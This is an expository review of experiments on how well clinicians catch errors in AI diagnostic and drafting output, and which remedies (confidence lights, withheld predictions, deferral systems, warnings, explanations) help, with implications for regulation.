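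The remaining dispute is about what to do while the evidence is missing. If the software is wrong 5% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs, the check prevents a net total of about 15 errors in 1,000 cases. If the reviewer wrongly overrides 4%, the check adds a net 13 errors. A hospital that has not measured how often its reviewers wrongly override the software cannot tell whether the check helps or harms. Green would make the hospital find out before using the software. A defender of human oversight could answer that, in the meantime, patients are safer with someone who can step in when the software fails badly, even if that person adds some smaller errors. This position is reasonable where the worst failures are easy to see.

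## Experiments in which clinicians were shown wrong AI output

A hospital cannot easily measure what share of AI errors its reviewers catch, because in everyday work nobody knows at the time which outputs are wrong. Researchers get around this by using cases whose true diagnosis they already know and making sure the AI is wrong about some of them. They can then count how many of the errors clinicians correct. If the same clinicians also work without AI, the researchers can see whether the AI's mistakes made them perform worse.

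### Cancers that the software did not mark

The previous section imagined a radiologist who finds 70% of cancers unaided but only 40% of those that the software has cleared. An experiment at the University of Nottingham produced almost the same figures. In *Automation bias in action* (*Radiology*, July 2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested 10 people who read mammograms for the NHS Breast Screening Programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with Lunit's commercial software, which scores suspicious areas out of 100 and, in this experiment, marked every area that scored 10 or more.

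The researchers knew from tissue samples or three years of follow-up which women had cancer, and they deliberately chose many cases that the software got wrong. The software was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases (47%), missing the cancer in 14 and marking something harmless in the other 14. It correctly marked 26 cancers and correctly left 6 healthy women unmarked.

On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% (about 10 cancers) without AI and 39% (5 or 6) with it. The same readers had found most of these cancers six weeks earlier, so the difficulty of the images cannot explain the drop.

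The eye-tracking data explain at most part of the near-halving of the detection rate. On these cases, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze on one spot) per second with AI and 0.47 without. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the right area. But over a 25-second reading the difference is less than one fixation, which seems small beside the drop in detection. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

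By contrast, readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it among the 14 healthy women in whom the software had falsely marked something. A typical reader correctly cleared 3 of the 14 without the software and 5 or 6 with it. In one of these cases, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the 10 readers wrongly marked an area for recall when they read the images without AI, but only two did so when the software displayed three marks.

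Readers were unexpectedly more accurate with the wrong marks than without them. The marks in that case had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers who were already worried about an area. All the readers did the unaided round first, so they may instead have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round. That would raise specificity and lower sensitivity together, like the change in response bias in the previous section. The gaze data count somewhat against this explanation, because the readers' eye movements changed only on cases that the software got wrong.

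Readers using the software had a median catch rate of 39% both for cancers it missed and for its false alarms. Compared with reading unaided, they were much worse at finding cancers when the software did not mark them, but its false marks did not make them recall more healthy women.

The researchers conclude that manufacturers should set their products to miss as few cancers as possible, because readers can dismiss false marks, but that this should not mean more marks on each image. AuntMinnie reports that median reading time was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. If every case in a list of 200 had that many marks, reading the list would take half an hour longer than if none had any.

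AI software can help radiologists overall even if it makes them less accurate on the cases it gets wrong. In the eye-tracking experiment *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. Their scores better distinguished the women with cancer from those without it when they had AI support.

The example of 10,000 women from the previous section shows how both findings can be true. Of their 60 cancers, the software marks 54 and misses 6. A radiologist who finds 70% of cancers unaided finds 42. With the software, the same radiologist might find only 2 of the 6 it missed, but would still find about 51 in total by accepting nine in ten of its correct marks. Nine more women are diagnosed overall, but the radiologist misses about two cancers that they would have found without the software.

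### Wrong ratings and the reader's experience

The Nottingham readers were nearly all experienced, so their results are weak evidence of how experience changes the effect. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists at three levels of experience. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious the image looks. Next to each image they saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product. No such product existed, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves.

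*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes the design. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly. The last column uses these shares to estimate how many of the 40 ratings were still wrong after review. Accepting every suggestion would have left 12 wrong.

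| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Wrong ratings in 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 15 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 14 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 11.5 |

The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the inexperienced ones, but still missed over half. All three groups also changed nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions to wrong ratings. As a result, only the most experienced group ended up with fewer errors than the suggestions contained, and only slightly fewer, even though 30% of the suggestions were wrong. By the arithmetic in the previous section, that group too would have added more errors than it corrected if the suggestions had been more accurate and it had responded to them in the same way. Many of the changes to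 correct suggestions may have been minor, since two ratings can differ by a single grade.

The fall from about 80% to between 20% and 46% may overstate how far wrong advice lowers radiologists' accuracy below its unaided level. Dratsch's team did not test the radiologists without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging notes. The figure of about 80% comes from cases in which the AI's suggestion was right and may have helped them, so their unaided accuracy could have been lower. The Nottingham experiment is stronger in this respect because it uses each reader's unaided result as the baseline.

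According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in *European Radiology* manipulated the AI's output and varied when radiologists saw it. Radiologists who saw the AI's answer first followed it in 65 of 180 manipulated cases (36%). Recording their own impression first protected them very little, as they still changed from a correct reading to the wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%). Senior radiologists were also misled, but here too less often than junior ones, who followed the AI in 42% of cases.

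The Nottingham readers had long experience of reading images but little of using AI, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. Hall quotes an editorial by the radiologist Paola Clauser, who warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a system performing well might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. If so, readers could become more likely to accept wrong output after years of working with good software.

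Doctors can also give too much weight to advice from people. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. Replacing the software with a colleague's opinion would therefore not necessarily remove the problem, although a hospital could choose a colleague who makes fewer or different mistakes.

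### Doctors trained to question AI

The AI Act's provisions on trained overseers and on awareness of automation bias rest on the assumption that knowledge helps overseers. Between June and August 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan with doctors who already had training of this kind (*NEJM AI*, 2026).

According to the earlier version of their paper, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically. The doctors then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their normal reference sources and, if they wished, look at a recommendation from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o.

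The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive the recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know the group assignments scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

Doctors shown unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those shown recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

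These averages probably understate the effect of a single faulty recommendation. Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, and if the doctors did as well on those cases as the other group did, they must have scored about 23 points lower on the three cases with faulty ones. NEJM Clinician, a publication from the journal's publisher, reports that only about 70% of doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did read a faulty recommendation may have been larger still.

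Time pressure is unlikely to be the main explanation, since the doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, far longer than a radiologist spends on a mammogram. They also chose whether to consult the AI. The result therefore suggests that hospitals may not be able to rely on a course in AI literacy.

It does not show that such courses are useless. As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how untrained doctors would have done, and they might have done worse. Both groups also had access to ChatGPT, which leaves open whether the doctors with faulty recommendations would have scored higher with no AI at all. (A later trial, which belongs to the next section, tested whether warning signals help doctors like these.)

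### Explanations that did not expose a biased model

Another common proposal is to show clinicians why the AI reached its answer so they can spot faulty reasoning. The US exemption for decision-support software relies on a similar idea. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the proposal on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

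The participants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They assessed two cases without AI, as a baseline, and six with an AI model's predictions. Three of the six used a standard model, and the other three used a model the researchers had trained to be systematically biased.

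The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives an example of such a bias, a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Roughly half of the participants also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. With a biased model, the heatmap could highlight something irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as an elderly patient's low bone density. A clinician who understood the heatmap would then have had good reason to distrust the prediction.

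| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline accuracy (no AI) | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Change with the standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Change with the biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only about two points of the loss from the biased model, a difference that could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible, but heatmaps of this kind are unlikely to undo most of the harm. Jabbour said the difficulty is in understanding what the explanation communicates.

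Without heatmaps, the biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy from baseline by about four times as much as the standard model raised it. If a hospital's AI behaved like the biased model for fewer than about one patient in five and like the standard model for the rest, clinicians would still be more accurate on average than without it. But if the AI were biased about everyone over 80, those patients would bear nearly all the harm while younger patients benefited.

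Pesapane and colleagues obtained a better result with heatmaps, which roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed manipulated output. Among junior radiologists, the rate fell from 41.7% to 20%. AuntMinnieEurope reports that about one in five manipulated cases still led to a biased decision, and about one in six among senior readers.

The two findings may be compatible. Radiologists interpret images all day, whereas Jabbour's participants were hospital generalists who had to combine an X-ray with a patient's history and blood tests. A heatmap on the wrong part of a breast is also easier to notice than a model's use of bone density as a clue to age. Explanations therefore seem more promising when the reviewer has the expertise to judge them and the fault is visible in the image, but two experiments are not enough to establish this.

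Jabbour's team concluded that clinicians may not be a failsafe against flawed AI, though they can help identify its limits. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* cites an accompanying editorial by Rohan Khera and colleagues, who expected the usual time pressures of clinical work to worsen errors from automation bias.

### Mistakes in drafted messages

Reviewing AI-written text is a different task, because the clinician can send the finished text with one click. Many American clinics use generative AI to draft replies to messages that patients send through a portal, a secure website for messages and test results. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary-care doctors to deal with 18 such messages, each with a drafted reply, and planted an error in four of the drafts.

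PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that each of the four errors in the AI drafts was missed by at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the errors. Some were incorrect statements, and others were harmful omissions of information the patient needed.

An omission is hard to catch by proofreading, because a doctor can check every sentence of a fluent, polite reply, find nothing wrong, and still not notice that a warning is missing. To find the gap, the doctor would have to read the patient's message first and decide what a good answer should contain, which is most of the work of writing one. Medical Economics reports that primary-care doctors welcome these tools because they save time, and a clinic that required this check for every message would lose much of that benefit.

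A catch rate of one in three weakens the argument that a drafting tool needs little scrutiny because a clinician reads everything before it goes out. British regulators use a similar argument to treat many AI scribes as ordinary software, and a missing symptom in a consultation summary poses much the same problem as a missing warning in a message. The catch rate does not prove that the drafts made patients less safe, since doctors who write their own replies in a hurry also make mistakes and leave things out, and good drafts may contain advice that a tired doctor would have forgotten.

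### Silence, false alarms and finished answers

The experiments used different kinds of error and measured their effects against different baselines, so their percentages do not form a ranking.

| Experiment | Faulty AI outputs | Where the faults came from | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | 28 of 60 | Real mistakes by a commercial product | The same readers without AI |
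| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 | Suggestions chosen by the researchers | The same readers with correct suggestions |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 | Errors inserted into ChatGPT's recommendations | Other doctors with unaltered recommendations |
| Jabbour and colleagues | 3 of 6 | A model trained to be biased | Clinicians' accuracy without AI |
| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 | Errors planted in drafts | The number of errors planted |

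Together, these experiments suggest that clinicians struggle most when the error is something missing from the AI's output. A false mark on a mammogram directs the reader to a particular spot, which a quick look may show to be harmless, but when the software misses a cancer, the reader has to search the whole image without any hint that a search is worthwhile. The omissions in Biro's drafts posed the same difficulty. The direct evidence comes mainly from the Nottingham experiment, which measured both kinds of error against the same readers' unaided work.

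However, false alarms are not always easy to dismiss. Jabbour's example of a biased model falsely flagged pneumonia in elderly patients, and biased predictions clearly misled the participants. Sánchez suggests that a mark on an image is easy to check, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, but stresses that nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the form of the output matters as well as the type of error, and clinicians may find it harder to oversee a chatbot that offers a diagnosis than software that circles a shadow.

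Software that marks too much wastes readers' time, but they can probably correct many of its mistakes. A hospital takes a greater risk if it lets readers skim the images the software has left unmarked, which is where a busy department would hope to save time.

### How far the figures apply in a clinic

None of these experiments gives a catch rate that a hospital could use directly in the break-even condition. The AI was wrong or biased in 22% to 50% of the cases, and Sánchez notes that even the 30% in Dratsch's experiment is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. The Nottingham software was a real product, but the researchers had filled the test with cases it got wrong, so its 47% error rate doesn't show how often the product errs in practice.

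Catch rates in a clinic could be lower or higher than in the laboratory. The high error rate in the experiments may make participants suspicious, so that they check more carefully than they would at work. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that when an AI rarely errs, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few errors it does make. But the participants also knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong. A radiologist deciding whether a real woman gets a biopsy may look harder, and may also have earlier images or a colleague to consult.

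The samples also limit what the results can prove. Ten readers each read 14 missed cancers with the software, for a total of 140 readings, all with one company's product. Biro's 20 doctors faced 80 planted errors in total. Jabbour's experiment had far more participants, but each saw only three cases with a biased model. Sánchez's review classes the Nottingham, Dratsch and Qazi results as "signals", its term for findings from single studies or from designs with important limits. These results are good evidence that wrong output can mislead skilled clinicians, but they do not reliably show how often it does so in practice.

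Researchers plant so many errors because finding enough naturally occurring ones would take too long. In the screening example from the previous section, about one in 1,500 women the software cleared had cancer. At that rate, a reader would have to go through about 21,000 cleared mammograms to see 14 missed cancers. At 25 seconds each, this would take almost 150 hours, or almost 1,500 hours in total for a study with ten readers.

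## Experiments that try to make the human check work better

Researchers can also plant errors to test whether a change to the software or its screen helps clinicians catch more mistakes. The most informative design compares people who work alone, people who see wrong advice, and people who see the same wrong advice with the change in place, because it shows how much of the accuracy lost to wrong advice the change restores. The experiment should also test whether the change makes people reject more correct advice, but few experiments do all of this.

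### A traffic light for doubtful advice

A signal that a particular output may be wrong could help clinicians tell errors from correct outputs, rather than just making them more suspicious of every output. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a signal in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors.

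One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes, and a traffic light for each recommendation. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if their average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

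Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the size of the effect in the group's earlier trial, where planted errors lowered doctors' scores by 14 points. The two results are only roughly comparable because the second trial used a newer ChatGPT, and none of its doctors worked without AI or saw only sound recommendations. The second trial also cannot separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the light.

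The light would probably be less informative in a clinic, where fewer recommendations are wrong. Suppose it turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of correct ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, seven in eight red lights mark a real error. If 5% are wrong, 1,000 recommendations produce 130 red lights, of which only 35 mark a real error. Doctors might then learn to ignore the red lights because most are false alarms.

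### When the other models make the same mistake

The researchers wrote the errors in this trial and inserted them into advice from GPT-5.1, which was also one of the three models behind the light. GPT-5.1 may detect inserted errors much more easily than its own mistakes.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues for checking one model's answer with a different model. When the first model is wrong but confident, its confidence score won't reveal the error, but the second model may assign that answer a low probability. Software can measure this without knowing the right answer. The method fails if the second model is prone to the same error.

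Models seem to share misconceptions often. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that this is more common among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

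None of these tests used patients' cases, and models may share fewer errors in medicine than in law. But in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory comparison on science questions, GPT and Claude models both showed high confidence in the wrong answers they shared.

The trial's colour rule gives some protection against errors that models share. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, and a wrong recommendation is rated at 95% by models that share the error and 30% by models that don't. If two of the three models share the error, the average is 73% and the light is still red. If all three share it, the average is 95% and the light turns orange. Since green requires complete confidence from every model, most correct recommendations would probably be orange too, so the light would not make the error stand out to a doctor.

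### Hiding the advice most likely to mislead

Another remedy is to withhold the AI's advice when it is likely to mislead. In a 2023 experiment, researchers in Beijing asked 40 clinicians to look for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament on 200 knee MRI scans, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. The AI raised their average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. In 833 of the 8,000 AI-assisted readings, it corrected a diagnosis that the clinician had got wrong unaided. In another 132 readings, it turned a correct diagnosis into a wrong one. These made up almost half of the 290 mistakes that remained.

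The clinicians had also seen a confidence level and a colour with each diagnosis, and the researchers had warned them not to rely on the AI when confidence was low. They still made more mistakes in those cases. Afterwards, every clinician the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them.

The AI scored each scan from 0 to 1 for the likelihood of a tear. When the score was between about 0.10 and 0.88, the AI's diagnosis was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them, so the researchers estimated what would happen if the software hid its diagnosis for the 16 scans in that range. The number of readings in which the AI misled clinicians would fall from 132 to 77, while the number in which it corrected them would fall only from 833 to 806. Mistakes would fall from 290 to 265.

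The researchers did not test clinicians with the diagnoses hidden. They substituted each person's unaided answers for those 16 scans, which assumes that clinicians who know the AI has withheld a diagnosis behave like clinicians who have no AI. The 16 scans account for 640 readings, so if that knowledge caused mistakes in another 4% of them, the reduction of 25 mistakes would disappear.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption on 259 US hospital clinicians. The AI judged three possible causes of acute respiratory failure separately, as in the team's study of biased models. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. For one group, the software replaced its wrong predictions with the message "the model defers to you" and left its correct predictions visible. The table covers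 the decisions for which the software would withhold its prediction.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment not given when needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding predictions recovered 5 of the 12 points of accuracy lost to wrong predictions. It brought unnecessary treatment back almost to its original level but did not reduce missed treatment, which can be the more dangerous error in these patients. Clinicians may have read the missing prediction as a "no", even though they had all ticked a box confirming that it was not one. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other diagnoses. The result resembles that of the Nottingham mammogram experiment, in which readers overlooked cancers that the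 software had not marked.

This was also close to a best case for the method. The researchers knew the true diagnoses, so the software withheld every wrong prediction and few correct ones, which no real system could do. Missed treatment rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 points among the rest. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with software may not be the reason.

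### Letting software choose who decides

A deferral system goes further by dividing cases between the AI and the clinician. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduced one called CoDoC. A diagnostic AI scores an image, and a second, simpler model either accepts the AI's answer or sends the image to clinicians, who read it without AI. The second model learns from past cases that include the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis.

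The rule amounts to the break-even condition applied separately to each level of the AI's score. Where the AI would clear a woman, sending her mammogram to radiologists may find a cancer but may also lead to a needless recall. CoDoC sends it if

λ × f > (1 − λ) × r

where f is the share of all cancers that have this score and that radiologists found, r is the share of all healthy women who have this score and whom radiologists recalled, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 for sensitivity against specificity. Suppose 10,000 women include 60 with cancer. If radiologists found 4 cancers at a middling score and needlessly recalled 40 women, f is 6.7% and r is 0.4%, so with equal weights CoDoC would defer. At a very low score, where radiologists found no cancers but still recalled some women, it would leave the decision to the AI. A similar rule covers women whom the AI would recall.

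The team tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. Compared with the usual system of two readers and an arbitrator, it cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers and reduced reading work by 66%. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it improved specificity for three of five commercial products. For the other two, no rule based on their scores could have made a significant difference, because deferral only helps if the score indicates where the AI is weaker than the clinician.

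The human decisions came from old screening records, so CoDoC never sent a case to a radiologist who knew that the AI had declined to decide. Google DeepMind (2023) describes the settings as hypothetical. Jabbour's results are a reason for caution, but they may not fully apply, because CoDoC's clinicians would see no AI output rather than a partly filled screen. Deferral could also make reading less monotonous if it gave radiologists a shorter list with a higher share of cancers. But nobody would check the women whom the AI cleared, so the system improves human review partly by having humans review fewer cases.

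### Warnings about AI error

Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply, and the AI Act's clause on automation bias seems to support using them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which students or online volunteers, not clinicians, diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. A simulated AI labelled each of 60 pictures positive or negative and got 10 wrong, always on the same kind of sample.

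In the first experiment, people who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of those samples. The error rate was 20% for people who had read that 80% were correct, and 29% for people who were not told how accurate the AI was. Only the difference between the first and last groups was statistically clear, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted round. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes reduced errors from about 30% to 17%.

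The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that worked without AI. This time, people using the AI made errors on 32% of the samples with the warning and 35% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group without AI made errors on 4%. So the warning prevented almost none of the extra errors people made while using the AI.

The warning may have had a later benefit. When the researchers switched the AI off, people who had not been warned still made its characteristic mistake on 24% of those samples, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never used the AI. If clinicians also pick up a system's mistakes, a warning could protect some of their unaided skill even if it helps little while they are using the system.

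Participants were about as likely to follow the AI's misses as its false alarms. This seems to conflict with the Nottingham result, but this AI labelled every missed case "negative", which gave people a statement to check. The mammogram software left the cancer unmarked. Clinicians might also respond differently to a disease they know. But even doctors trained to question AI followed planted errors, so a sentence on a screen is unlikely to be enough.

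### Explanations from language models

Explanations drawn on the image itself can backfire. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, reports a study in which they made doctors side with the AI more often and after less thought. Language models can explain an answer in words, which might be easier to judge than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

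Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. The researchers conclude that reasoning helps doctors spot the model's mistakes, but their figures only partly support this.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists accepted |
|---|---|---|
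| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first item) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

The ranges reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Radiologists rejected about 70% of wrong diagnoses when they saw step-by-step reasoning, but they did at least as well when they saw only the diagnosis. Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from GPT-4 being right more often when it had to reason in steps. The format's advantage over the others remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was not significant on the cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. Those cases may have been poorly suited to showing a difference, and each format produced only four to seven wrong diagnoses.

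The stronger finding is that radiologists accepted a wrong diagnosis more than twice as often when it came first in a list of five as when it was given as a plain diagnosis, perhaps because five named options look like a complete set. The FDA's former rule that exempt software must offer a list may therefore have protected patients less than it seemed to, at least where the list was ranked.

Doctors might do better with material to compare than with text to read. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested a check that retrieves reference material for the doctor. It helped less experienced doctors most when the AI was right, but their accuracy still fell sharply when the AI was wrong. Some of that fall was not due to trust in the AI, because doctors also did worse on those cases without the AI.

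### Separating the conversation from the decision

All these remedies try to improve how doctors judge existing advice. In a 2025 study, Google instead tested a "guardrailed" version of AMIE, its conversational medical AI, that asks patients about their symptoms and history but gives no individual advice until a physician has reviewed the case.

A wrong diagnosis then cannot reach the patient through the chat before a doctor has seen it, and the doctor can review the case at a convenient time instead of while the patient waits. But this does not make the doctor better at recognising a wrong diagnosis. If the doctor works from the AI's summary, a symptom the AI never asked about is as hard to notice as a missing warning in a drafted message. The study used simulated consultations. To test the doctor's check directly, researchers would need to plant omissions in the summaries and count how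 many the doctors found.

### What a law could require and check

A regulator could check whether some of these measures are in place. It could look for the error rate on the screen, read the technical file to see whether the same model produced both the advice and the confidence signal, and use time stamps to confirm that no patient received advice before a doctor approved it. These checks are easy because they concern the software's design, but they would not show whether the doctor read the case before approving the advice. There is also only weak evidence that stating the error rate helps.

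A law could also require manufacturers to measure how well the human check works by running a planted-error test on the finished product with its intended users. Manufacturers would report the catch rate separately for misses and false alarms, along with the rate of wrongful overrides. A notified body could check this report much as it checks the software's accuracy. The test would have the weaknesses of any laboratory experiment, but it would show when a remedy reduces one type of error and leaves the other unchanged, as withholding advice did in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

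The settings are harder to fix in a law because they depend on who uses the software. In the knee study, the scores that misled people more than they helped ranged from about 0.03 to 0.79 for sports medicine experts and from 0.13 to 0.89 for doctors outside the specialty. A national threshold set for one group would suit the other less well. CoDoC likewise has to learn from the decisions of the clinicians it will send cases to, and Dvijotham and colleagues trained their British version on 243 cancers. A breast unit that finds 60 cancers a year would need four years to collect that many, and the manufacturer might well update the software in the meantime.

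## Comparing supervised AI with AI that acts alone

Most of the experiments so far compared clinicians who had AI with clinicians who did not, or tested ways of helping clinicians spot the AI's errors. A lawmaker deciding whether to require a clinician needs to know how the clinician and the AI together compare with the AI alone. If the AI does as well by itself, the clinician's review takes up time without making patients safer.

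### Doctors and GPT-4 on the same written cases

In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues published a trial in which 50 American doctors worked through written cases. Half of them could use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the other half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly. One suggested explanation was that the doctors had little practice with such models.

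Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*, tested whether a better way of working together would help. They gave 70 American doctors up to six of the same cases and instructed GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's, point out disagreements and criticise both. Of these doctors, 27 saw the AI's analysis before they answered. The other 43 answered first, then showed the AI their answers and could revise them.

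| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The abstract gives 90% for the AI alone, which is probably the median of 89.5%, rounded.)

Both groups scored higher with AI than doctors did without it, by 9.9 percentage points when the AI went first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and by 6.8 points when it went second (4.0 to 9.6). But neither group beat the AI alone, so the trial gives no sign that the doctors improved on the AI's answers overall. It also does not show that the doctors made those answers worse, because the difference between the groups and the AI alone was not statistically significant, and the AI's score rests on only 30 answers, five for each case.

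Only 4 of the score's 19 points depend on the final diagnosis and the next steps. The rest reward listing plausible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, which a language model can do at length. When doctors answered first and then saw the AI's opinion, their scores for final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. The AI reviews the doctor in this arrangement, and its review was well worth having by the break-even condition.

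Everett's team told the AI to analyse the case independently, but the doctor's initial diagnoses still influenced its second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time if the AI had seen them, and 3% of the time if it had not. A hospital that wants a second opinion from a language model should therefore probably withhold the doctor's answer until the model has given its own.

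Both trials used written cases based on real patients, so someone had already taken the history, examined the patient and chosen which findings to write down. The trials therefore didn't measure a doctor's ability to notice that a patient is short of breath or seems to be hiding how much they drink. Both also used GPT-4, a 2023 model that much stronger ones have since replaced, so an AI working alone would probably score higher today. These results don't show whether doctors would keep up with a stronger model or correct it less often.

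### What the pooled results compare

Goh's result fits a wider pattern. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields in which people worked with various kinds of AI. On average, the teams did better than people alone but somewhat worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Teams tended to outperform both when the people were more accurate on their own than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

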